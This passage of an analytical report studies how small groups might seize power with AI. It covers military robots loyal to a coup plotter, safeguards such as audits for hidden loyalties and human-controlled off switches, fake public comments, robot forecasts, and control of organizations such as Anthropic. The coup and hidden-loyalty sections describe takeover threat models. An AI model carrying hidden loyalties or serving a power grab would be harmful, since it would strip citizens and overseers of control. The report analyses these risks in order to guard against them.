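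Machines also need fuel, repairs and spare parts, and any people who provide these can refuse, much as Yoon's guards eventually did. Forethought's scenarios largely avoid this problem by assuming that AI can also do physical work. The problem is serious for any force that still depends on human mechanics, but less so over a few days, because equipment that is already fueled and armed can run for a while without them.

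Rival forces might also resist. An admiral could keep some robots loyal to the navy, or opponents could use their own AI to plan a defense. Davidson replies that opponents can't simply install their software on robots that the government controls. The plotter also wouldn't need every robot to be loyal. Having 10% could be enough if the other 90% were designed to do nothing during a constitutional crisis, so a rule that keeps machines out of politics could help a coup succeed.

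An article in Just Security objected that militaries had not yet widely adopted machine learning for fighting, and that drones could run only a fraction of the AI available on a desktop computer. These limits are a good reason to doubt that an AI-enabled coup will happen soon. They are a weaker objection to Forethought's argument, which is explicitly about much more advanced systems.

Forethought proposes safeguards so that a coup would still need several people's consent. It recommends that no single person command enough military AI to stage a coup, and that the military buy from several developers. Independent auditors would check AI systems for hidden loyalties, and autonomous weapons would have an off switch that people control. AI would refuse illegal orders, although someone has to decide what is illegal when officials disagree. If every AI system deferred to the same committee, that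 committee could stage a coup itself.

A determined leader might remove these safeguards. Forethought replies that a government can't change its contract with an AI company by itself, and that many leaders would try to seize power only if they had an easy opportunity. The first point is weaker where a government can threaten the company or change the law.

### Military automation in late 2026

Armed forces are adopting drones quickly, but no country has come close to replacing its soldiers. In the United States, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30, 2026, to bring the military's scattered drone programs under one four-star headquarters. The command is due to begin operating on October 1, 2027, according to a November 30 memo described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).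 The Pentagon plans to send President Trump its choice of commander by January 7.

The new command would concentrate authority over drones. Hegseth had already taken some of this authority from the army, navy and other services in July (Scanlon 2026, *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services*). Concentrating authority goes somewhat against Forethought's advice to distribute control. But each service will also set up its own component of the command (Myers and Tucker 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*), so there should still be several layers of officers between the president and the drones. A single headquarters is also a common way to end duplication, and nothing in the memo suggests another motive.

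A new command of this kind also needs a law from Congress. But according to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress doesn't pass one, so legislators may have less control over the command than the requirement suggests.

International rules are further away. In November 2026 the 128 countries in the UN convention on certain conventional weapons met in Geneva and agreed to work towards rules on autonomous weapons. They could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). Most countries wanted a binding agreement (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026), but opposition from large arms producers such as the United States, Russia and Israel left the question open (CNA, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by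 2028*, 2026). Even a binding treaty would probably be about how countries use these weapons in war. Countries would still have to settle in their own law whether a robot should obey a president who orders it to block a parliament.

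## Election, strike and protest data: power that depends on numbers of people

Headcount power is influence that comes from the number of people who vote, strike, march or refuse to cooperate. A small group can't produce it by doing better work, because it consists of other people's actions. In a democracy, for example, voters choose the legislators who would decide whom a military robot must obey, and five people have only five votes of their own, however good their arguments are.

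### Why better work can't replace numbers

A careless ballot counts as much as a well-researched one. AI can help a group persuade voters, but voters still cast the votes and can change their minds before the next election.

A strike works only if someone needs the strikers' labor. Suppose dockworkers want a raise that would cost a port terminal's owner $30 million, and the terminal loses $2 million a day when they walk out. After 15 days, the strike has cost the owner as much as the raise would. If five consultants stopped advising the terminal, the owner would lose almost nothing, especially if an AI could give the same advice.

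In October 2024 about 45,000 American dockworkers closed ports from Maine to Texas. Within three days their employers offered a 62% raise over six years. In August 1981 President Ronald Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 striking air traffic controllers. Supervisors and military controllers kept many flights going. The strikers had rare skills, but the government could replace enough of them to wait out the strike.

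A march can have power without stopping anything, because its size is a costly signal of how much people care. If 1.75 million people each give up a day's pay of $100 to attend, together they give up $175 million. The crowd also lets each person see how many others agree.

### The 3.5% finding

The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared more than 200 violent campaigns with more than 100 nonviolent ones, most of which aimed to overthrow a government or win independence. According to the encyclopedia article *Erica Chenoweth*, 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. Chenoweth also found that no government in the data survived when at least 3.5% of the population mobilized against it at the peak of a campaign. In a country of 50 million, that is 1.75 million people.

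A group of five would find it very hard to gather a crowd of 1.75 million. If one in ten people who heard its appeal turned up, the group would have to reach 17.5 million people, more than a third of the country.

A movement that reaches 3.5% of the population might still fail. Chenoweth (2024), in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, calls the figure a tendency, not a law. Bahrain's uprising of 2011 to 2014 failed although more than 6% of the population took part at its peak. An armed revolt in Brunei in 1962 is often given as a second exception. Saudi troops helped the government in Bahrain, and British troops helped the government in Brunei. Foreign soldiers have fewer ties to the crowd than local ones, so they may be less likely to refuse orders, and a machine would have no ties at all. Two cases can't establish this, but they fit the idea that crowds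 win partly by changing what soldiers are willing to do.

Reaching the 3.5% threshold isn't necessary either, since most successful nonviolent movements never did. Chenoweth thinks organization, momentum and strategy probably matter about as much as size.

It is also unclear how much of the difference in success rates between violent and nonviolent campaigns comes from their methods. A comment in the online discussion *Civil resistance and the 3.5% rule* gives a toy example. Suppose causes' chances of success are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and only those below 10% turn to violence, which triples their chances. The nonviolent causes then succeed 55% of the time and the violent ones 15%, even though violence helped every cause that used it. Chenoweth has tried to account for differences in campaigns' initial chances, but researchers cannot randomly assign movements to use violence.

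Crowd size raises a similar problem. People may join because the government already looks weak, so the crowd may partly result from the movement's success. This makes 3.5% a poor target for a group that hopes to gather a crowd quickly.

Protests organized quickly may also have less influence than protests once did. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued in *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017) that a large march used to show that its organizers had spent months building an organization, whereas social media now lets people gather without one. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns since 2010 had succeeded, well below the earlier average. Governments have also become better at responding to protests, so digital organizing is only one possible cause. But if AI makes marches even easier to organize, their size will probably become weaker evidence of an organization behind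 them.

### Votes against money

On November 3, 2026, Americans in 10 states voted on 41 local measures about data centers, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The side favoring data centers won only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews of industrial projects. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that five Ohio communities banned data centers outright and four banned those that use more than 25 megawatts. Some of the other measures were only advisory.

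*Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that citizens rather than elected officials started more than half of the data center measures. A few residents can therefore start a campaign that stops a very rich company, and they may not need many votes. Voters in Monterey Park, California, had earlier approved a permanent ban by 10,321 votes to 1,362, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*. In Festus, Missouri, voters removed every council member up for election who had approved a $6 billion data center.

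A vote to block a development project is one of the better opportunities for an outsider group. AI can draft the measure, study the developer's water and power plans, and write the leaflets. But the group still needs neighbors who are already angry, and the vote can only stop a project. Getting the same 10,321 people to agree on what to build instead would be much harder. The losing side can also go to court, as business groups did after a vote in Port Washington, Wisconsin.

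The local votes show that investors need permission, but they are weaker evidence about campaign money, since a landslide might mean that the industry hardly campaigned. Congressional races are a better test. Super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates, spent $250 million on behalf of the crypto and AI industries in the 2026 midterms. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that by the morning after the election, their side had lost nine of the 12 competitive races with a result. They had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. Sherrod Brown won in Ohio, although the crypto industry spent $64 million to keep him out of the Senate.

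Campaign spending was more successful in the primaries, in which parties choose their candidates. White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) calculates that crypto super PACs spent $48.5 million on competitive primaries and runoffs, and that $30.8 million of this, or 64%, backed winners. Fewer people vote in primaries, and they can't rely on party labels to choose, so advertising probably has more effect. AI super PACs spent $21.3 million for or against one New York primary candidate, Alex Bores, who had written a state bill to regulate AI. He lost, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of an investigation by The Intercept.

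A bad year for Republicans would explain the November losses about as well as a voter backlash against super PAC spending. Fairshake, the main crypto super PAC, lost three competitive general election races, and it had backed the Republican in each. Most Republicans backed by AI super PACs also lost, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Still, $64 million was not enough to win one Senate seat in Ohio, and few small groups will ever have that much.

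### Employees at AI companies

A few hundred people acting together can have a great deal of power if they are hard to replace. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on November 17, 2023. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave, and within five days of the dismissal the company had agreed to bring him back.

The employees' threat to leave was credible because Microsoft had offered them jobs, and OpenAI would have been worth little without them. They also had a financial motive, since the crisis put a planned sale of their shares at risk. Investors were pressing for Altman's return too, so the letter alone does not explain it. The outcome also strengthened an insider who already had allies, which is different from a new group taking control.

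In 2026, a larger group of employees had less obvious leverage. On July 28, more than 1,100 people at AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, with support from Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposed a law that would let the government block risky training. David Sacks called the plan regulatory capture, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). By December 4, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, but none had become law, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

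Company leaders may have acted partly because their staff had, but they had other reasons too, so the letter's effect is hard to isolate. The signatories made a request and did not threaten to leave. They also worked for rival companies and were addressing a government that doesn't employ them. If AI takes over more of the research, threatening to leave will give researchers less leverage.

### Counterfeit numbers

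A group without supporters might try to invent them. This is very hard in an election, because officials keep a register of voters, but many other processes count people without checking that they exist.

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from slowing or blocking websites. The New York Attorney General later found that nearly 18 million were fake, according to The Republic's *NY AG*. A broadband industry group had spent $4.2 million to generate more than 8.5 million of them, or about 49 cents each. BeSpacific's *Fake Comments* describes one in the name of Kenneth Langsam, who had died seven years earlier.

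Another 7.7 million fake comments apparently came from a 19-year-old college student on the other side of the debate, according to GovTech's *How many 2017 public comments on net neutrality were fake?*. Using a computer, the student submitted nearly as many fake comments as the industry had, years before ChatGPT was released.

The Attorney General found no evidence that the broadband companies directly knew of the fraud by the firms they hired. Three of those firms agreed to pay $4.4 million, according to Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*.

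The FCC went ahead with the repeal. The fake comments probably made little difference, because American law doesn't require agencies to consider how many comments they get, only what the comments argue (Marcum and Paine, 2026, *How Many Comments is a Lot?*). The number of comments does influence news coverage, however. In 2026 reporters cited 500,000 comments on a proposed rule about federal grants, when the real count was about 164,000. *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (Marcum and Haddad, 2026) explains that anyone who attached a file could enter how many people it represented, up to 999,999, and the website added that number to the total. The government removed this option in September.

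Fake responses could have misled the British government about support for a ban on disposable vapes. Its 2023 consultation received 118,756 responses, of which officials classified 90,835 as coming from bots. With the bots included, 81.3% of respondents opposed restrictions on these vapes, but without them 79.6% were in favor, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Vapes Consultation Bot Responses, Study Finds* (2026). Officials excluded the bots and the ban went ahead. The fake responses contained only multiple-choice answers, and the researchers don't know what software produced them or who sent them, although news reports called this an AI campaign.

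Those bots were easy to catch because many sent identical answers from a few internet addresses. AI can give each invented supporter a different letter. In June 2025, Southern California's air quality regulator rejected limits on gas heaters by 7 votes to 5, after receiving more than 20,000 opposing comments through CiviClick, an advocacy platform that uses AI. The Los Angeles Times reported that when the regulator's staff contacted a small number of the supposed senders, at least three said they hadn't written. Other senders may well have agreed to the messages, and board members had other reasons to vote no. But one switched vote would have tied the result, so even a small effect could have mattered.

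Most AI-written letters probably come from real people with real complaints. A senior caseworker for Britain's Labour Party estimates that AI plays some part in half the emails the party receives, according to Kommersant's *The Guardian* (2026). Ireland's Commissioner for Environmental Information stopped taking appeals by email after getting long AI-written submissions, some with errors. TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026) reports that staff worried about people who struggle with web forms. Each appeal costs €50, so 10,000 false ones would cost €500,000, but the fee also keeps out some people who can't afford it.

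### Proving that each supporter is a real person

Proof of personhood is a way to show that an account belongs to a real person who hasn't already registered another. A government ID can do this, but it usually reveals the person's name, which is dangerous for someone who signs a petition against their employer or an authoritarian government.

World, a company that Sam Altman co-founded, photographs people's irises. Its device turns each photograph into a code and checks that nobody with the same code has signed up before. If this data is stolen, people can't replace their irises as they would a password. World had verified more than 12 million people by mid-2025. Spain's data protection agency ordered it to stop collecting data there in March 2024, and in May 2025 a Kenyan court ordered it to delete data it had collected.

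Adler, Hitzig and colleagues proposed a more private version in *Personhood credentials* (2024). An issuer, such as a government, gives each person one credential. The person uses a zero-knowledge proof to show a website that they hold a valid credential, without revealing which one. The website can block a second account from the same person, but different websites can't link that person's accounts.

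Someone must still decide who gets a credential. The World Bank estimates that about 850 million people have no official ID, and a hostile government could refuse credentials to its opponents. Checks also put off people who have ID. If a check had deterred a tenth of the 27,921 genuine respondents to the British consultation, the government would have lost about 2,800 real opinions.

People can also sell or lend their credentials. If each one cost $30, the 8.5 million fake comments of 2017 would have cost $255 million instead of $4.2 million. That would stop most small groups, but not a local campaign that needs only 1,000 false supporters, which would cost $30,000. Credentials make support harder to fake but do little to help an outsider win real support, and they can't show that the holder wrote the message or cares about the subject.

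### If nobody needs the strikers

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that power that depends on numbers of people might itself decline as AI improves. Governments have needed people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight, and companies have needed workers and customers. This need has given ordinary people influence between elections. If AI does more and more of the work, institutions can more safely ignore people, even without a coup. The effects may reinforce each other, because companies that earn more from AI can spend more on shaping the rules.

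In the essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Drago and Laine compare this to the resource curse, in which governments that depend on oil revenue have less reason to educate their people or share power with them. The United States is far from that position today. Individual income and payroll taxes, much of which comes from wages, brought in about 84% of federal revenue in 2024. If a few AI companies paid most of the taxes instead, a government would have more reason to please those companies than to please its citizens.

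If machines can keep 80% of the terminal running, a strike costs the owner $400,000 a day and would have to last 75 days to cost as much as the $30 million raise. Few dockworkers have enough savings to strike for that long.

The loss of power may not be gradual, though. If the cranes can't run without a dozen technicians, those technicians can close the whole terminal, much as one badly done task ruins the product in Kremer's O-ring model. Automation could therefore concentrate the power to strike among fewer workers before removing it. American strike records are also a reason for caution about blaming AI for any further decline in strikes. Strikes by 1,000 or more workers fell from 470 in 1952 to 31 in 2024, as union membership shrank and the law and employers' tactics changed.

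Voting rights may be more durable, since they don't formally depend on the voter being useful. Most retired people no longer work, for example, but politicians compete hard for their votes. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, partly because 18-year-olds were being sent to fight in Vietnam. Conscription ended two years later, and 18-year-olds kept the vote. If AI put most people out of work, the unemployed would also be a majority with a shared interest in taxing AI's owners.

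In Louisiana, the number of registered Black voters fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904. Landowners still needed Black workers as much as before, but the state had adopted rules designed to keep them from voting, and the federal government did not stop it. Since economic usefulness didn't protect their vote, other people could lose their usefulness without losing the vote. It mattered more whether someone with power would enforce the right.

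The reply to Kulveit and colleagues is weakest here, because retired people and 18-year-olds kept their votes in countries that still depended on millions of other workers, officials and soldiers, any of whom could object if a government ignored an election. No country has yet tested whether the vote survives when almost nobody's cooperation is needed. Evidence from oil states is the closest substitute, and it is disputed. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tends to go with less democracy. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a much longer period and found in 2011 that growing dependence on oil did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

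If power came to depend less on numbers of people, an insider group would gain most, because it already holds the offices that strikes and refusals now restrain. An outsider group would still need votes to get into those offices. In the meantime, voters keep some leverage over AI as long as data centers need land and electricity in places where people can vote against them. A developer that loses in one Ohio town can try another town or country, so this leverage depends on how many places refuse.

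## Forecasts and technical trends: robots, automated industry and control of existing organizations

A group that lacks a workforce or a license could wait for technology to supply what is missing, as capable robots would for a port with no dockworkers, or it could take over an organization that already has both. The case for waiting depends mostly on forecasts. Taking over an organization is a very old method, and AI mainly changes how many people the new leaders need afterward.

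### What robots can do in late 2026

On November 10, 2026, Google DeepMind announced what *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) calls the company's most capable AI model for controlling robots. On Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, humanoid robots running the model picked metal brackets out of bins and packed them in the order the line needed, succeeding 96% of the time. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 凤凰网, notes that this was a proof of concept and that the company did not disclose the number of trials, their length or the speed of the line.

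The 96% may be the success rate for single brackets. If so, and a car needs ten, the robot gets all ten right on only 66% of cars (0.96^10), and somebody has to fix the rest. One person could probably do that for several robots, so the factory would still need some people, but fewer than before.

General-purpose language models can control robots too. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), each model controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints in ten household and industrial tasks. The model practiced each task five times, kept its notes and code, and then tried the task in ten new scenes. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. It succeeded every time at walking to a goal, playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart, and in 21 of 60 episodes on the other six tasks. In the laundry task,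 no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

Real robots are harder to control. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the best language model completes one in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot benchmark. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115 in model use, which would pay a person earning $30 an hour for almost four hours of work.

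Progress is very fast, though. For two years, the leading system's odds of outscoring a reference model from 2024 doubled about every five months, and since September they have doubled about every five weeks. If the recent pace lasts another year, Playground calculates that the top system would finish about nine in ten of the hardest tasks, in 3 minutes and for $12 each. At the older pace it would finish about a quarter. Most of the recent gain came from two models released eight days apart, so it is too early to rely on the faster projection. (Playground also sells evaluations of robot models, so it benefits from interest in the subject.)

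### When robots build robots

Researchers at Forethought use the term "industrial explosion" for a period in which robots build more robots and factories, so physical output grows faster and faster. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* divides it into three phases. In the first, AI directs human workers. In the second, robots and automated factories reproduce themselves. In the third, machines build things atom by atom. The second phase matters most to a small group because growth would no longer depend on hiring.

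In today's economy, more machines need more people to run them. If machines supply the labor too, their owners can put nearly all the output into more machines. Suppose factories and robots worth $100 billion produce $70 billion of new factories and robots a year, after materials and repairs. The total doubles in about a year if the owners reinvest everything continuously, and in about ten years if they reinvest only a tenth.

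Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. The estimate treats labor as free and uses standard American input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. According to *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a Forethought podcast interview with Binder, the result holds even under heavy regulation.

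The doubling time makes an enormous difference. Going from 10,000 robots to 10 million takes ten doublings, since 2^10 is 1,024.

| Doubling time | Time to reach 10 million robots | Where the doubling time comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 150 years | The world economy in the industrial era |
| 1 year | 10 years | Binder's estimate for a fully automated economy |
| 6 months | 5 years | Production of humanoid robots, 2022 to 2025 |
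| 1 week | 10 weeks | The fastest growth that Forethought's researchers discuss |

If the number of robots doubled every year, there would be only 320,000 after five years, about 3% of the final number. Governments and rivals would therefore have several years to react, but might not see much reason to until late.

The 15-year figure comes from the economist Robin Hanson's post *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* on Overcoming Bias. Hanson estimates that the doubling time was about a quarter of a million years among foragers and a thousand years among farmers. A drop from 15 years to one would be smaller than either of the earlier drops, which makes annual doubling seem less outlandish, although two transitions are weak evidence for predicting a third.

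A forum user who reposted the interview, Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), objected in an added note that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. This seems right, because the calculation assumes robots that can do all the work people now do in industry, and the leading language models can't yet load a washing machine.

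In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) examine how many robots ordinary factories run by people could make. They estimate that manufacturers produced about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. Production has doubled every six months, but from a tiny base, and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing.

Even with unlimited money, a new robot factory would take at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. Each humanoid needs 20 to 40 precision gearboxes for its joints, and current world output is enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, while more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. Factories could therefore produce a large robot workforce without using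 robots to build robots, but only if the robots are useful enough for people to want them.

### Who would own the first factories?

A head start persists when both sides grow at the same rate. Suppose an established manufacturer has 10,000 robots and an outsider group has 10, and both numbers double every year. The group will always have a thousandth as many robots and be about ten years behind. If the group's robots doubled every nine months instead, it would still need about 30 years to catch up.

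The first owners would probably be companies and governments that are already large. By Denain and Rivière's estimates, making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. The first of these would need human workers, about 40,000 to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. Carmakers could convert plants they already own, which takes 6 to 10 months in the United States. Forethought says authoritarian states might also have an advantage, presumably because they can more easily overrule people who object to a factory or a power line.

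An outsider could buy robots instead of building them. But if robots can build more robots, their owner will want a price that covers the value of all the robots they could have built. The outsider's best hope is that many manufacturers compete on price. This has already happened with four-legged robots, where Chinese companies have undercut the American company Boston Dynamics by more than 90%, with the simplest models selling for about $1,600. If capable humanoids become as easy to rent as warehouse space, a group of five could rent robot dockworkers by the month, but it would still need a dock and permission to use it.

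### The slower view

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect much slower change. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products, and getting people and organizations to use those products well. They think the last step takes decades because organizations have to change how they work. Factories had access to electric power from the 1880s, for example, but the big gains in productivity came in the 1920s, after owners redesigned buildings and workflows around it. In fields such as medicine, safety rules slow adoption further.

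A new group has some advantage because it has no old workflow to redesign. The INSEAD founders, for example, could reorganize their startups within weeks. But a new group's customers, regulators and suppliers are often the institutions that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to change slowly.

Binder's main reply is that competition makes restraint unstable. If one country holds back growth and another doesn't, the second soon has far more factories and weapons. This argument is stronger for countries than for hospitals or courts, which can use old methods for a long time without a rival replacing them.

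The underlying disagreement is about who does the reorganizing. If people have to redesign each workplace, the history of electricity is a good guide to how long it will take. If AI can design and run a new factory, the owner doesn't have to reorganize an old one, and the remaining delays come from land, equipment and permits.

### How much forecasts are worth

In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The institute asked experts and superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. The question excluded mainly physical jobs such as dock work, so the forecasts don't cover when robots could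 staff a port.

Small changes in the question can shift automation forecasts by decades. 80,000 Hours cites AI researchers' estimate, from a 2023 survey, of a 50% chance that AI can automate all human tasks by 2047. In the same survey, the date for automating all occupations, which sounds nearly the same, was 2116. A year earlier, researchers had given 2060 for all tasks.

Forecasters have often underestimated how quickly AI would improve. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson, who thought home robots were 15 years away, proposed a set of difficult household tests for humanoids. Robots passed them within months, according to Scientific American's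 *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*.

Forecasts have often overestimated how quickly machines would replace people at work. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still employ radiologists. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road in 2020, which didn't happen.

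These cases are memorable and not a fair sample, but they suggest that a group waiting for a missing input should expect AI to pass tests sooner than forecasters think, and physical and institutional change to take longer. This pattern might not hold if AI gets good enough to do most of the deployment itself. Forecasts are therefore weak evidence about dates, but they can be useful for deciding what to watch, such as gearbox production or factory construction times.

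### Taking over an organization

A group that gains control of a bank immediately gets its capital, license, name and staff. But the regulator may examine the new owner almost as carefully as it would a new applicant, so buying a licensed organization doesn't always avoid that scrutiny. In 2021 the online lender SoFi agreed to buy Golden Pacific, a small California bank, for $22.3 million. Regulators didn't approve the deal until January 2022, and SoFi planned to put $750 million of capital into the bank.

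Small groups have also gained influence over organizations they could not afford to buy. Engine No. 1, an investment firm with about two dozen employees, owned only 0.02% of the oil company ExxonMobil in 2021. It argued that the company was badly prepared for a shift away from oil, and large investors gave its candidates enough votes to win three of the 12 board seats. AI makes that kind of analysis much cheaper, but the campaign succeeded because other shareholders cast most of the votes, and it won only a minority of the board.

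Membership organizations can be easier to capture. In 1977 a faction of gun-rights activists came to the National Rifle Association's annual meeting with a plan to change its rules and replace its leaders, and had done both by the next morning. Only a tiny share of the association's roughly one million members attended. The faction took over an organization that already had a name, money and a large membership, and made it much more political.

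AI could help a group find organizations with low attendance or weak bylaws. Their leaders can also use AI to find and fix these weaknesses, though many small associations probably won't.

### One share with half the votes

Founders of large companies can make this kind of takeover impossible, usually by keeping shares with extra votes. If founders own 14% of a company and their shares carry ten votes each while all others carry one, they hold 62% of the votes. If they then give away 80% of their holding and those shares drop to one vote each, they are left with about 22%.

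Anthropic's founders chose a method without this drawback. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 to take the company public, provides for five classes of common stock. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that investors will be able to buy only one of them. Wise (2026) explains in *Anthropic IPO Live* that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and six other people will hold a single special share through a company called Founder LLC. That share carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters, so a buyer who owned every other share could still be outvoted on them. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing that vote.

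The board is the main exception to the founders' control of Anthropic. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that most directors are elected by the separate Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold the company's stock. A board can normally dismiss a chief executive, so the founders can win most shareholder votes and still lose their jobs. Their special vote also ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

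According to Mowshowitz's interpretation in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Anthropic's founders can overrule its trust if employees join them. Employees' support therefore matters in a dispute between the founders and the trust, at least while the company has many employees.

### Leaders who need fewer people

People who take over an organization also inherit staff who can refuse, resign or talk to a journalist. Suppose a leader wants to do something harmful that needs 100 employees, and each has an independent 2% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody exposes it is 13%. If AI does most of the work and only five employees know, that chance rises to 90%.

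80,000 Hours worries about this happening within AI companies and governments. The organization's license, buildings and money would remain after the staff had gone.

An owner can sometimes remove most of a company's staff even without advanced AI, but can't force its customers to stay. After Musk bought Twitter for $44 billion in 2022, its workforce fell from nearly 8,000 to about 1,500 within six months. The service kept running, but Musk said in 2023 that advertising revenue had dropped by about half.

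Replacing staff also carries a risk for the leader. An organization that depends on a few people and a few passwords is easier for a rival to seize, because the rival has fewer people to win over or threaten. A company could use the savings to hire more people to supervise its AI, or have some AI systems audit the others, but a leader who wants less scrutiny has little reason to do either.

### Boards, regulators and rivals

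Formal control of a company can give a founder little power when the company needs other people's money. Adam Neumann, a founder of the office-rental company WeWork, had shares with 20 votes each in 2019. That September, investors' doubts forced the company to abandon its plan to go public. Neumann agreed to fewer votes per share and resigned as chief executive because WeWork was running out of cash and its investors would not keep funding it on the old terms.

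Anthropic is in a much stronger position, with $131 billion on hand by Mowshowitz's count. But it has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power, so it has to keep its customers and probably its investors too. Customers can move to OpenAI or Google if they dislike what the founders do. Governments can also intervene, as when an American government order in June led Anthropic to switch off its newest models.

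80,000 Hours points out that most people who are powerful today would also lose out if one small group took control, so they have good reason to resist. A leader who isn't sure that AI will stay obedient may hesitate to replace loyal people with it.

These constraints weaken in different circumstances. Rivals constrain a developer only while their products are nearly as good, and 80,000 Hours worries that AI that speeds up AI research could give one developer a lasting lead. Regulators can act only if they have laws that apply and enough information to use them. Investors lose most of their influence over a company that can fund itself. At Meta, which has been very profitable for years, outside shareholders have repeatedly backed proposals to give every share one vote, and Mark Zuckerberg has used his votes to defeat them.
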